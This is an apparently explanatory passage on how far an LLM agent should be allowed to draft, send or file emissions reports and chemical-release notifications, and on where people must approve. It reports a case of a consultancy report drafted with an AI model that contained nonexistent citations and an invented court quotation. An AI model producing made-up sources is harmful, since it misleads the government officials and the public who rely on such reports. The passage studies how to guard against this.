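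Drafting has its own risks. Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a report for the Australian government, for about A$440,000, on a system that penalises people on welfare. In 2025, a university researcher noticed that the report cited academic work that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund part of the fee. The government department said the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations.

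This case shows that invented material can get through a large firm's review and reach a government. It involved a consultant's report, not a regulatory filing, and a single case doesn't show how often such errors occur. For the emissions report, software could reject any draft with a figure or citation that isn't linked to a stored record. A reviewer would still have to check that the record supports the sentence.

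### Does reporting belong at Recommend?

The Recommend level is right for choosing the method, certifying the report and deciding whether to correct it. Using it for the other five actions would add work for people without making the report much safer.

Some regulators already receive emissions data that nobody has approved line by line. In Germany, monitoring computers at some large plants automatically send chimney readings to the authorities. India requires plants in its most polluting industries to transmit readings online. These systems show that reporting as a whole need not be limited to the Recommend level. But they are conventional software that sends measured values by fixed rules, so they are little evidence of how reliable an LLM would be. Where a plant has such a system, the company should keep using it to send the readings, because an LLM would add a source of error with no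 obvious benefit.

An official must still sign other reports, even if the plant produces and sends their data automatically. Priority reports under the US electronic-signature rules include quarterly reports from continuous emissions monitors and reports of deviations from a permit. For these, a state must establish the signer's identity before it receives the document.

Keeping every step at Recommend could also overload the environmental manager, who would have to approve 8,760 hourly readings and would have little time left to ask why the annual total has fallen.

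Before signing, the official could get one page with the total, the change since last year, the number of estimated hours and any change of method. An engineer adds one figure that the agent did not help produce, the energy on the gas supplier's invoices. The supplier uses its own meter, so the invoices show 7,130 TJ while the agent's draft shows 6,987 TJ. The official can then easily see the 2% difference and ask about it. A comparison with last year's emissions might not reveal it, because production could easily vary by more than 2%.

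Under the US rule, the company must also keep its records for at least three years after filing, or five if it has to use EPA's verification software, and make them available for inspection. It should store the agent's version, the estimated values and each person's approval with those records, so that engineers can trace an error they find later.

### An urgent incident notification

Suppose the US plant leaks ammonia at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Once the plant learns that at least 100 pounds have escaped within 24 hours, federal law requires it to immediately notify the National Response Center, which takes reports of chemical releases. The plant must also notify state and local emergency authorities.

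The annual report can wait at Decide until someone is free to review it. Delaying notice of an ammonia release could leave neighbours breathing the gas without the emergency services knowing. Reviewers therefore have to rate the harm of not sending a report as well as the harm of sending an incorrect one.

The company can estimate how sure it needs to be. Suppose a false alarm costs $5,000 in wasted callouts, and a late notification of a real leak adds $200,000 in damage and penalties. If p is the probability that the leak is real and large enough to report, the company should notify when:

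p × $200,000 > (1 − p) × $5,000

This is true for any p above about 2.4%. Including injuries, which the sum leaves out, would lower the threshold further. This has a limit, because the fire service may respond less urgently to a plant that has sent ten false alarms.

When a company notifies state and local authorities, the law requires only the details the company knows at the time. The plant can report an ammonia leak of unknown size and provide the amount later. Waiting two hours for an exact figure may make the notice more accurate but much less useful.

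For calls to the National Response Center, the agent can fill in a script with the time, place, chemical and sensor readings while the system rings the shift supervisor. If the supervisor doesn't answer within two minutes, the system rings a deputy. Whoever answers then calls the Center, so the agent stays at Recommend. The supervisor must also be able to call the Center without waiting for the script.

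If a local authority accepts electronic alerts without a signed certification, the company could allow Act for a first message. Two independent ammonia detectors would both have to indicate a leak, and the message would contain only their readings, the location, a phone number and a statement that nobody has confirmed the leak. Conventional software can do this more predictably than an LLM. A person would then confirm or withdraw the alert by phone within minutes.

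The written follow-up should go back to Decide, because the cause of the leak and the amount released are easy to get wrong and the company has more time to check them. Companies have even longer to file some other event-driven reports. A site that can't resolve a discrepancy in a hazardous-waste shipment has 15 days to report it, and the report on removing leaked fuel from around an underground tank is due within 45 days. With that much time, the company has no good reason to let an agent file either report alone.
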